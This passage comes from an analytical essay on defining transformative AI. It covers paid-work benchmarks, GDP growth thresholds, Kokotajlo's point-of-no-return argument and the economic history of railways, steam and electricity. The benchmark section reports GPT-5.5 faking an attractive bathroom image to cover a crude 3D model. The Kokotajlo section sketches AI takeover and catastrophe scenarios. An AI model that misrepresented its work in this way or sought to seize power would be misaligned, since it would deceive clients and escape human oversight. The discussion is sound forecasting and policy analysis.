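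Saturation did not settle the matter because it is much easier to show that a system is not AGI than to show that it is. As Morris and colleagues point out, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A defender has to show that the system passes most of a very broad set, including tasks that testers add later. Tier 4 covers problems that few people could attempt, and ARC-AGI-3 covers games that nearly anyone could learn. A system could master both and still be unable to run a small shop for a month. Narayanan and Kapoor write on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that a benchmark encourages "hill climbing", in which developers improve the score without necessarily making the system more useful.

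### Tests built from paid work

If mathematics and games are too far from ordinary jobs, researchers can test AI on tasks from those jobs. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, chosen because they are mainly digital and have the highest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

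On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes named itself. At launch, the graders judged work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. The graders preferred its work in 60% of cases and called a tie in 14%.

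*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, made up of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio production. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, an even smaller share. Some failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

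| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | About 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | Not available | 15.8% |

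In February 2026, the best AI matched professionals on about 75% of one test of paid work and 4% of the other. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the second test's longer projects and to current models' weakness with images, sound and video. The setup was also poor at first, giving agents one hour for projects that took people more than a day on average, and little of the software they needed.

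The July results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, come from a better setup. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised their work as a demanding client would. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both give 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the rise since launch must be due to the setup, but Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same round.

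Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human scores for older AI models. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

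Costs matter for Cotra's question of where AI is profitable. Each Fable 5 attempt had a budget of up to $150, while the median project had cost $200 and the average one $633. If every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not including the cost of checking the work. Most attempts should cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would give AI only the kinds of work it does well. Even so, a rising success rate alone does not make AI the cheaper choice.

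Neither test covers whole jobs. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary information, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the excluded work. These omissions are large because finding out what a client really wants is often the hard part of a job.

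### When milestones fall and little seems to change

The main objection to the capability view is that AI keeps reaching milestones and the economy looks much the same afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that when AI makes a task cheap, the task loses value and people move to work that AI can't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI can order materials or direct an experiment only if people give it access. On this view, a government can't predict what is about to happen by testing the system alone.

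One reply is that the milestones were badly chosen, which is often true. Morris and colleagues observe that modern language models pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and that the test mostly shows how easy people are to fool. Few employers need anyone to solve Tier 4 problems. Researchers built GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to answer this complaint. But people can give this reply whenever a system passes a test, and if they always do, no result could count against their view.

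This view is more convincing when somebody predicts what a high score will lead to, as Brand and Burnham do. They expect that if AI saturates these tests of paid work, people will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They don't expect whole professions to disappear. If scores approached 100% and designers and analysts went on working exactly as before, they would have been wrong about the tests.

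The other reply is that the change is still to come. Kokotajlo had heard people argue that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already have had massive economic applications. He disagrees because he thinks capabilities come first and growth follows after a delay. He may well be right, but a delay of unknown length can explain away any lack of economic change. Someone who uses a benchmark to predict an economic change should also say roughly when they expect it.

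There may be no clear moment to watch for. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", sudden jumps in ability on narrow sets of tasks. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about thresholds, at least for work done in text, but a government could still track the scores as they rise. It would have to decide in advance which score would make it act, because the data may never show an obvious break.

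## The view that only a change as large as the industrial revolution counts

Someone could accept every benchmark result and user survey and still deny that AI is transformative, because nothing as large as the industrial revolution has happened. This view is the closest to Karnofsky's short definition. People who hold it still have to work out how large the industrial revolution was, and whether a comparable change must already have happened or only be on its way.

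### Six measures over three thousand years

Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague, tried to show how large the change would have to be, because most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. In a note for Open Philanthropy, he blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means something much smaller.

The evidence behind the note comes from a longer personal project. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him and looked for estimates of each from 1000 BC to AD 2000. He ended up with six measures:

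| Measure | What it stands for | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Health | About 25 to 30 years | About 36 years longer by 2000 |
| GDP per person, in 1990 dollars | Wealth | About $90 to $200 | $6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Wealth | Nearly everyone | Falling for two centuries |
| Energy captured per person per day | Power to get things done | Very slow rise | Steep rise from just after 1800 |
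| War-making capacity | Technology | Under 0.2 points before 1600 | 250 points in 2000 |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Under 1% in 1800 | Steep rise |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, because historians have good records of armies and because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers. The scores come from the historian Ian Morris. His figures for war and energy cover only the most developed parts of the West and the East, so they probably overstate the change for the whole world.

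All six curves improve sharply shortly after 1800, and none improves similarly before then. The Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's people by Muehlhauser's estimate, but life expectancy and population recovered. Average life expectancy may have moved by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by seven times as much.

The chart leaves out happiness and people's social lives, because Muehlhauser found no long-run data on them, and the number of people enslaved, because he gave up an attempt to estimate it. The ancient figures are also very rough. According to Asterisk, one widely used estimate of Roman GDP relies on a single price of wheat for all of Roman Egypt over a century. But the estimates of GDP per person would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to hide a rise as large as the modern one.

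The agricultural revolution is a bigger problem, since Karnofsky's definition also names it. Muehlhauser mostly leaves it out because it happened before recorded history. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably when people took up farming, and that more of them came to live under hierarchy and slavery. If so, one of the definition's two example transitions might appear as a decline on a chart of well-being. The definition must therefore be about how much the world changes, whether or not people are better off.

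### Why later revolutions barely show

Muehlhauser's note lists the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" among the events that changed these measures much less than the first did. These terms usually refer to the spread of electricity and steel in the late nineteenth century and of computers in the late twentieth, neither of which bent the curves again.

Much still changed after the first bend. On the estimates that Muehlhauser uses, GDP per person was at most about $200 in 1800, $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900, so more than 90% of the rise between 1800 and 2000 came in the twentieth century, when electricity and computers were spreading. The later revolutions look small partly because the chart presents the whole rise as the result of one transition that began around 1800. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the rise, but says that this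 is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose growth would have faded over this century as other inventions ran out, but AI kept it at 2% a year. The curves would continue without a bend, even though AI's counterfactual effect would be very large. A chart of this kind shows changes of direction, but not what would have happened otherwise.

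Mass use of a chatbot is far too small a change to count on this view, whatever the answer to that question. Muehlhauser's example is a universal cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere. That is less than a tenth of the rise in life expectancy since the industrial revolution, and he thinks the effect on some of the other measures might be negligible. For chatbots, the highest figure in Narayanan's World Bank slides was a gain of 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity, which an economy growing at 2% a year achieves in just over five months. Even a gain ten times as large would be tiny compared with a more than thirtyfold rise in GDP per person.

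### Growth rates as a stand-in

Six curves are awkward to predict, so AI forecasters often use the growth of world GDP instead. The best-known threshold comes from an argument about "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days, but people still had no clear way to tell when one had occurred.

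In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on GDP figures. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff, and similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He reasoned that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the very powerful one, and that even the worse version would transform the world and make growth almost as fast.

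Christiano was asking how suddenly the change would come. "Slow" is a misleading word for growth that doubles the world economy in four years. Others have used such doublings to define or date transformative AI. Kokotajlo mentions people who date it from the first year in which world GDP doubles, and he argues against defining it as AI that could double the economy in four years if deployed. Cotra's tenfold acceleration means growth of about 30% a year.

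To compare these thresholds, let *g* be the yearly growth rate written as a decimal. Output doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). At 3% growth, *T* is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | Roughly the recent rate for the world |
| 9% | 8.0 | Christiano's eight-year doubling |
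| 19% | 4.0 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 | Cotra's tenfold acceleration |
| 100% | 1.0 | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Such an acceleration has a precedent, although these rates sound absurd for a world economy. On common estimates, world output grew by about 0.1% a year between AD 1 and 1700. Growth is now around thirty times as fast, though the acceleration took centuries. AI Impacts searched for cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and one of the periods it names lies between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Growth has apparently sped up in steps for most of recorded history. This supports Christiano's expectation only mildly, because the early figures are so poor.

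Growth thresholds measure the speed of a change, but Karnofsky's definition is about its size. Suppose AI doubled the growth of GDP per person from 2% to 4% a year and kept it there for 90 years. People would end up 34 times as rich instead of six times as rich, a rise about as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution. If population grew by 1% a year, total output would still take 14 years to double, and growth would never pass any of the thresholds in the table. World output could also double in four years and then go back to growing at 3%, which would put the world only about 19 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Passing a threshold is strong evidence of a transformation if the growth continues, but failing to pass one is weak evidence that none is under way.

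### Would the four-year doubling come first?

The thresholds are less useful if growth gives no warning before the largest changes. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that growth might give no warning even if the technology develops gradually. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than everything else, it has no major effect on the total until it is about to become transformative.

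One of the replies to the post gives a worked example. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and that AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100% to 300% of what people produce, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1% as much as people do now. Allowing for some ordinary growth in human output, the total went from about 0.9 units to 2 in those four years, so the four-year doubling only just comes first.

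The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI's output triples every year. If it grew tenfold every year instead, the first year in which total output doubled would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. Over the four years before that, the economy would have grown by about a quarter, which is fast but far from doubling. So even someone who knows that AI is improving steadily can't tell how much warning they will get from GDP figures unless they also know how quickly AI's share of output is growing.

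### Realised or settled?

One way to date a transformation of this size is from when its effects have appeared, with world GDP passing a threshold or Muehlhauser's curves bending again. By that test, AI had not been transformative by late 2026, since world output had come nowhere near doubling in the almost four years since ChatGPT's release. The other way is to date it from when its outcome was settled, even if most of the effects were still to come.

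Muehlhauser takes the second approach in a footnote to his note for Open Philanthropy. He explains that the organisation saw a decent chance that AI developments over the next few decades would more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, but did not necessarily expect that impact to have happened by 2036, when Karnofsky's forecast ends. He compares this with the industrial revolution itself, whose eventual effect "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it came later.

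Very little of the industrial revolution's improvement in living standards had happened by 1810, even in Britain. AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, describes studies in which British living standards stagnated and even fell slightly in the second half of the eighteenth century. British GDP per person then rose by 32% between 1800 and 1850, and a broader measure of welfare rose by 39%. Less than 2% of the rise in world GDP per person between 1800 and 2000 had taken place by 1850. A careful observer in 1810 who judged steam power by its effect on living standards would have greatly underestimated its importance.

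Muehlhauser attributes the delay to the time industry took to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and to the few decades it usually took in each region to make most people better off. Both are forms of diffusion, so Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with him about the delay but disagree about which date matters.

Muehlhauser's footnote describes lock-in, the point at which nobody can prevent a change any longer. This differs from the practical irreversibility that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require, which concerns whether anyone could undo a change that has already happened.

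### Kokotajlo's two delays

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the fullest case for dating transformative AI by the point of no return, when the outcome is settled. Kokotajlo expects this to happen over an extended period, as people gradually lose influence, rather than on a single day.

He thinks that different capabilities would cause the point of no return and faster growth, each after its own delay, so the effects may not arrive in the same order as the capabilities. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes able to automate a third of all work in 2030, but firms take eight years to reorganise enough for world growth to jump. In 2032, AI also becomes able to win political struggles, and one faction uses it to take lasting control within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and the jump in growth in 2038, even though the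 economically useful capability arrived first.

Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are closely matched. This is a good argument against using GDP to judge timing. It does not show which event comes first, because different delays could just as easily make growth come first. He relies on a list of scenarios to support his view of the order.

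In some of these scenarios, AI acts against people. It might improve so abruptly that it becomes dangerous before firms have had time to use it, or it might only need to persuade governments to keep ignoring the few researchers who are worried about it. In others, people cause the harm. A company or government that dismisses the risks might use its latest systems to win the argument about them, rival powers might keep their best AI off the market, or persuasion tools might leave the public unable to reason about the problem. He also considers a case in which research tools improve so quickly that a dangerous one appears before the earlier ones have affected growth. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up the world economy, since dozens of actors could already cause one and none could speed up the economy that much.

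Kokotajlo argues that the number of scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth speeds up. A longer list does raise that probability, but only slightly if every scenario on it is very unlikely, and he gives no probabilities for them. A critic could also list scenarios in which AI makes the world rich long before it threatens anyone, and Kokotajlo accepts that these are plausible too.

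### Objections from the economic side

A version of the essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo did the research, adds replies to some objections. One objection is that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He answers that he would rather have a vague definition of what he cares about than a precise definition of something else, and that he expects people to find better indicators. An imagined critic suggests using the value of AI companies instead, and Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world GDP. Share prices could move long before output does because investors can respond to profits they expect years ahead, but they could also move because of a bubble.

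A stronger objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so the economy should speed up at least a little before any point of no return. Kokotajlo replies that people have always automated tasks, and growth only accelerates when they automate a larger share than usual, perhaps 30%. He thinks AI might well be able to cause at least one point of no return by then. His reply assumes that at least some of the dangerous abilities are among the first 30% of tasks to be automated. If taking power required nearly every skill that people have, growth would probably accelerate first.

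Christiano was not convinced either. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that in conversation Christiano still expected world growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought that AI-based products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could put a system to work in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. That would shorten the economic delay. Kokotajlo found the argument helpful but did not change his mind. Neither could measure the delay in advance, and it may differ greatly between software and factories.

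Some comments helped Kokotajlo's case. Matthew Barnett pointed to economic research suggesting that a new general-purpose technology can lower output at first, while firms bear the cost of the disruption. Vaniver questioned the claim that nobody could accelerate world growth, since the countries with nuclear weapons are also trying to get richer. Kokotajlo said he meant raising growth to a noticeably higher rate, such as 9% a year or more. This makes his claim easier to defend, because a rise from 3% to 6% before the point of no return would not contradict it.

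### European conquest before fast growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the expansion of Europe. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks that in AD 1000 it was still unclear whose culture and values would dominate the world, but that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome. World GDP still seemed to be on its old trend in 1700, and growth only really picked up around 1850.

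One commenter objected that Europe was already growing remarkably fast by 1700, and that figures for the whole world hide this. The figures that the commenter gave were for population, which is a fair guide to total output when income per person hardly changes:

| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
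| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% was fast by the standards of the time. At that rate a population doubles in 500 years, and over the 6,000 years before AD 1000 it would have grown about 4,000-fold. Rough estimates of the actual growth are closer to fiftyfold.

Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, because growth should speed up there first. He replied with world GDP figures in which growth reached 0.40% a year in the late seventeenth century. In his view, an observer would have had to wait until 1700 to be sure of a new trend, and by then the outcome was settled. But his figures imply that growth had been speeding up for a long time, from about 0.07% a year in the first millennium to 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1700.

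The commenter then said that a modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with strange things happening during the second doubling and an observer becoming certain only at the end of it. Kokotajlo thought this was plausible, and said the industrial revolution now seemed to him weaker support for a gap between growth and the point of no return than he had thought.

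He may have conceded too much. Spain carried out many of the early conquests, yet its population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than in the previous five centuries. Someone watching Spanish growth would have had little warning of the conquest of Mexico, which took Cortés two years. Population growth also doesn't mean that people are getting richer. Holland's income per person peaked in the 1590s and then stagnated for two centuries.

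The more serious weakness is that the conquests depended largely on ships and guns, while steam and factories caused most of the later growth. That fits Kokotajlo's claim that different capabilities bring power and wealth. But the conquests were therefore not an early effect of the technology that later accelerated the economy, so they are a poor guide to how much time might separate the two effects of a single technology. Kokotajlo makes a similar point when he suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine, and he warns readers not to rely heavily on the analogy.

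### The cost of each date

Anyone who waits for the change to happen will wait years to learn whether AI is transformative. A four-year doubling of the economy takes four years to observe, and by then the economy is twice the size it was when the laws governing it were written. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, people could also lose the ability to act before they have the answer. In the worst case, an AI could kill everyone before anything unusual appeared in the GDP figures.

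Laws can further delay AI's effect on GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post written after ChatGPT's release, describes very strong AI tools that make few people richer because governments keep the tools out of housing and medicine. The post suggests looking for other measures, such as one that would have detected computers replacing typists. Kokotajlo mentions a more alarming version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which red tape keeps AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around it, so years of ordinary growth would not be reassuring.

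The advantage of requiring a realised change is that people can check whether it has happened. If world output doubled in four years, economists would argue about the cause and the exact figure, but they would agree that the economy had changed greatly. A prediction that output would double by a particular date could also be shown to be wrong.

It is much harder to check whether an outcome is settled. To say when the industrial revolution became inevitable, historians would need to know which conditions it required and when the last of them was in place, but Muehlhauser notes that they disagree about which factors were jointly necessary. Heron of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity, well over a thousand years before the industrial revolution, so the engine alone was not a sign that the outcome was settled. Even with two centuries of hindsight, Muehlhauser only says that the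 effect "may" have been guaranteed by 1810.

Judging this is even harder while the events are happening. A person who claims that AI passed the point of no return last year can always say that growth is still ordinary because the effects are delayed. Kokotajlo's proposal for judging takeoff has a similar problem. He would look at the period before the first major point of no return and ask, for example, whether there had been smaller failures to learn from, whether people were worried about the risks, and whether many different groups had advanced AI. These are sensible things to watch, but nobody can be sure which years make up that period until it is over.

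So the settled date is mainly useful as something to forecast. A government can estimate the chance that a particular capability would let someone seize lasting power, and restrict access to it before anyone knows whether the estimate was right. It will sometimes restrict harmless capabilities, and people will lose out if the same systems could have cured diseases.

People can also influence a large change after it has become certain. Kokotajlo's point of no return is by definition a point after which little can be done, but Muehlhauser's date means only that a very large change was coming. Britain may have been certain by 1810 to industrialise, but Parliament could still decide how long children worked in textile mills, and it did not pass an effective limit until 1833.

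## What earlier technologies show about wide use and large effects

Many inventions contributed to the industrial revolution, so its size is not a measure of what any one of them did. Economic historians have tried to estimate the separate contributions of railways, steam engines, electric motors and computers. All four came into wide use, but estimates of their economic effects vary a great deal. For American railways in 1890, one estimate is about five times another.

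### Social saving

The usual starting point is a technology's social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work by the next best means. Suppose that railways carry all of a country's freight, 1,000 tons a year, at $10 a ton, and that canal boats would charge $12. Without railways, moving the same freight would cost $2,000 more. If the economy produces $100,000 a year, the social saving is 2% of output, even though all freight goes by rail.

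In symbols, the saving is (*c*₂ − *c*₁) × *Q*, where *c*₁ is the cost per ton by rail, *c*₂ is the cost per ton by the next best means and *Q* is the number of tons carried. Adoption affects only *Q*. If the country had no waterways and the next best means was a wagon at $40 a ton, the saving on the same freight would be $30,000, or 30% of output. A survey of shippers in either country would show that 100% used railways.

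The formula assumes that people would ship just as much at the higher price. If they shipped only 800 tons at $12, they would pay an extra $1,600. The other 200 tons must have been worth shipping at $10 but not at $12, so giving them up would cost about $1 a ton on average, or $200. The country would lose $1,800 rather than $2,000. For this reason, economists often treat social saving as an upper limit on what a technology is worth, although that is only safe if markets work well.

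### American railways

Robert Fogel was the first to apply the idea to a technology in economic history, according to Leunig's survey of the method. Many historians in the early 1960s thought that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without them. In his scenario, as National Review describes it, freight moved by river and canal, with wagons for the short trips to the water. He calculated that farming would pay only within about 40 miles of a navigable waterway, and found that 76% of the farmland of 1890 was that close.

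Robert Fogel concluded that railways were worth at most 5% of national output, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*. An often-quoted lower figure from his work, about 2.7%, covers only the transport of farm goods. Both figures are small for a technology that had spread across a continent.

Fogel's answer depends on how good the waterways would have been. He thought that Americans without railways would have dug another 5,000 miles of canals, which lowered his estimate. The economic historian Paul David objected that such canals would have earned society more than 50% a year on the money spent. Almost no investment pays that well, so Fogel may have been too optimistic about the canals.

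Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question with better data and a different method in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). A new line changes trade even in places it does not reach, so comparing counties with and without railways gives a misleading answer. They instead mapped the country's railways and waterways and found the cheapest freight route between counties. They used these routes to calculate each county's "market access", which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other places.

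Better market access makes farmland more valuable, because farmers keep more of the price of what they sell. In an earlier version of the study, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) found that when a county's market access rose by 10%, its farmland became about 11% more valuable. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%. Extending the waterways would have made up only 13% of that loss, and improving country roads 20%.

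The 64% fall is a share of the value of land, while Fogel's estimate is a share of a year's output. If farmland was worth, in round numbers, two-thirds of annual output and brought in 8% of its value each year, losing 64% of it would cost about 3.4% of output a year, not much more than Fogel's figure for farm goods. The two methods differ much more on whether canals could have replaced railways than on what the railways were worth to farmers.

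The much larger estimate comes from a study of manufacturing. *US GDP Would Have Been 25 Percent Lower in 1890 Without Railroads* (2020), by the American technology think tank ITIF, summarizes a working paper by Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg. They used county and industry data from 1860 to 1880 and found that doubling a county's access to railways raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2%. They estimated that output in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways.

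The difference arises mainly because Hornbeck and Rotemberg do not assume that markets were efficient. Suppose a workshop turns $100 of labour and materials into goods worth $150, but its local market is too small for it to expand. A railway then connects it to new customers, and it takes on another $100 of labour and materials that would have produced only $100 of goods elsewhere. The economy gains $50. Fogel's formula leaves out this gain because it counts only what shippers save on freight. If many firms were held back in this way, social saving would no longer be an upper limit and could be much too low.

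The larger estimate depends on how much the value of what firms made exceeded the cost of making it, which is hard to establish for the nineteenth century. But the smaller estimate assumes that no such gap existed anywhere, and that is not very realistic.

Even the larger estimate is well short of the effect of an industrial revolution, which is the scale of change Karnofsky had in mind when he defined transformative AI. If the economy was growing by 4% a year, a loss of 5% would have set it back by about 16 months and a loss of 24.8% by a little over seven years, a very large effect for one invention.

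### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular histories often present it as the cause of the industrial revolution. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, tested this claim with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. He counted both the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by steam's share of national income, and the contribution from making steam power cheaper.

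For the second contribution, he used social saving to compare newer engines with older ones. In 1870 a unit of horsepower cost £7.9 a year in the prices of 1900, and by 1910 it cost £4.0. Multiplying the difference of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05% a year. Adding railways gives these contributions to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year:

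| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the period most people think of as the industrial revolution. Crafts (2004) dates the peak of its contribution to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Together, the figures in the last column amount to an increase in output per worker of a little under a quarter over 150 years.

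One reason for the delay was that water power was a good alternative. In 1800 British waterwheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines, and steam only drew level in 1830. Early engines also wasted fuel. Producing the same amount of power took 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with his design, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Crafts draws here on the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, who had already found that steam's social savings were modest. Von Tunzelmann also found that the money cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s, and that high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

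By 1870 steam supplied about 90% of Britain's mechanical power, but almost half of that steam power was used in mining and cotton textiles. Farms hardly used steam, and neither did services other than transport. Steam's share of mechanical power was therefore a poor guide to how many workplaces used it.

These estimates leave out spillovers, such as inventions that steam made possible in other industries. Von Tunzelmann argued that spillovers were small at first, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Crafts thinks they may have mattered much more after 1850, when better engines helped factories grow and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Counting them would raise the total but probably make the delay look even longer.

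Growth accounting also does not show how much slower growth would have been without a technology. Crafts says of computers that his method measures what they contributed, and that this counterfactual is much harder to estimate. The same is true of steam. If Britain had not built steam engines, mill owners would have spent some of the money on waterwheels and canals, which would also have contributed to growth.

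### Why electric motors took so long to pay

Most discussion of electricity and productivity began as an argument about computers. In the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Yoram, *Solow's computer age quote*). This observation became known as the Solow paradox. David (1990) answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

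Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts their share at about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still had around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity's share of factory power was just over 50% in 1919 and almost 80% in 1929.

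Only about 3% of homes had electric light in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article about David's work. The observer of 1900 would therefore have been wrong to say that dynamos were everywhere, even though electricity was already famous.

Price was one obstacle, since electricity from public utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, once large power stations served wide areas. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the other obstacle was the factories. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners had little reason to replace these buildings while they were still serviceable. Many bought electric motors and used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive, so they adopted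 electricity without changing much about how the work was done.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support overhead shafts. Firms could build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the rest. These savings went far beyond the cost of power, but most firms could get them only by building a new factory, and many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s.

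Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which measures output relative to capital and labour, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright compare this broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and contrast it with the scattered "mushrooms" of growth in later decades. The industries that electrified most also tended to get more output from their capital, which supports the view that electricity was an important cause of the faster growth.

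The surge also had causes other than electric motors. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers for longer. Assembly lines were also spreading. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another, and they explicitly reject a purely technological explanation.

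### The arithmetic of diffusion

Some delay would have occurred even if factories had not needed new layouts. David points out that a technology that cuts costs has its largest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. To see why, let *s* be the share of output that firms make with the new method, and suppose the method cuts the cost of each unit by a fraction θ. If the old cost is 1, the average cost is 1 − θ*s*, and productivity grows at the rate

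θ × (rate at which *s* is rising) / (1 − θ*s*).

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at 50% adoption. Average cost keeps falling after that, so productivity growth peaks a little later, at about 59% adoption if the new method halves costs.

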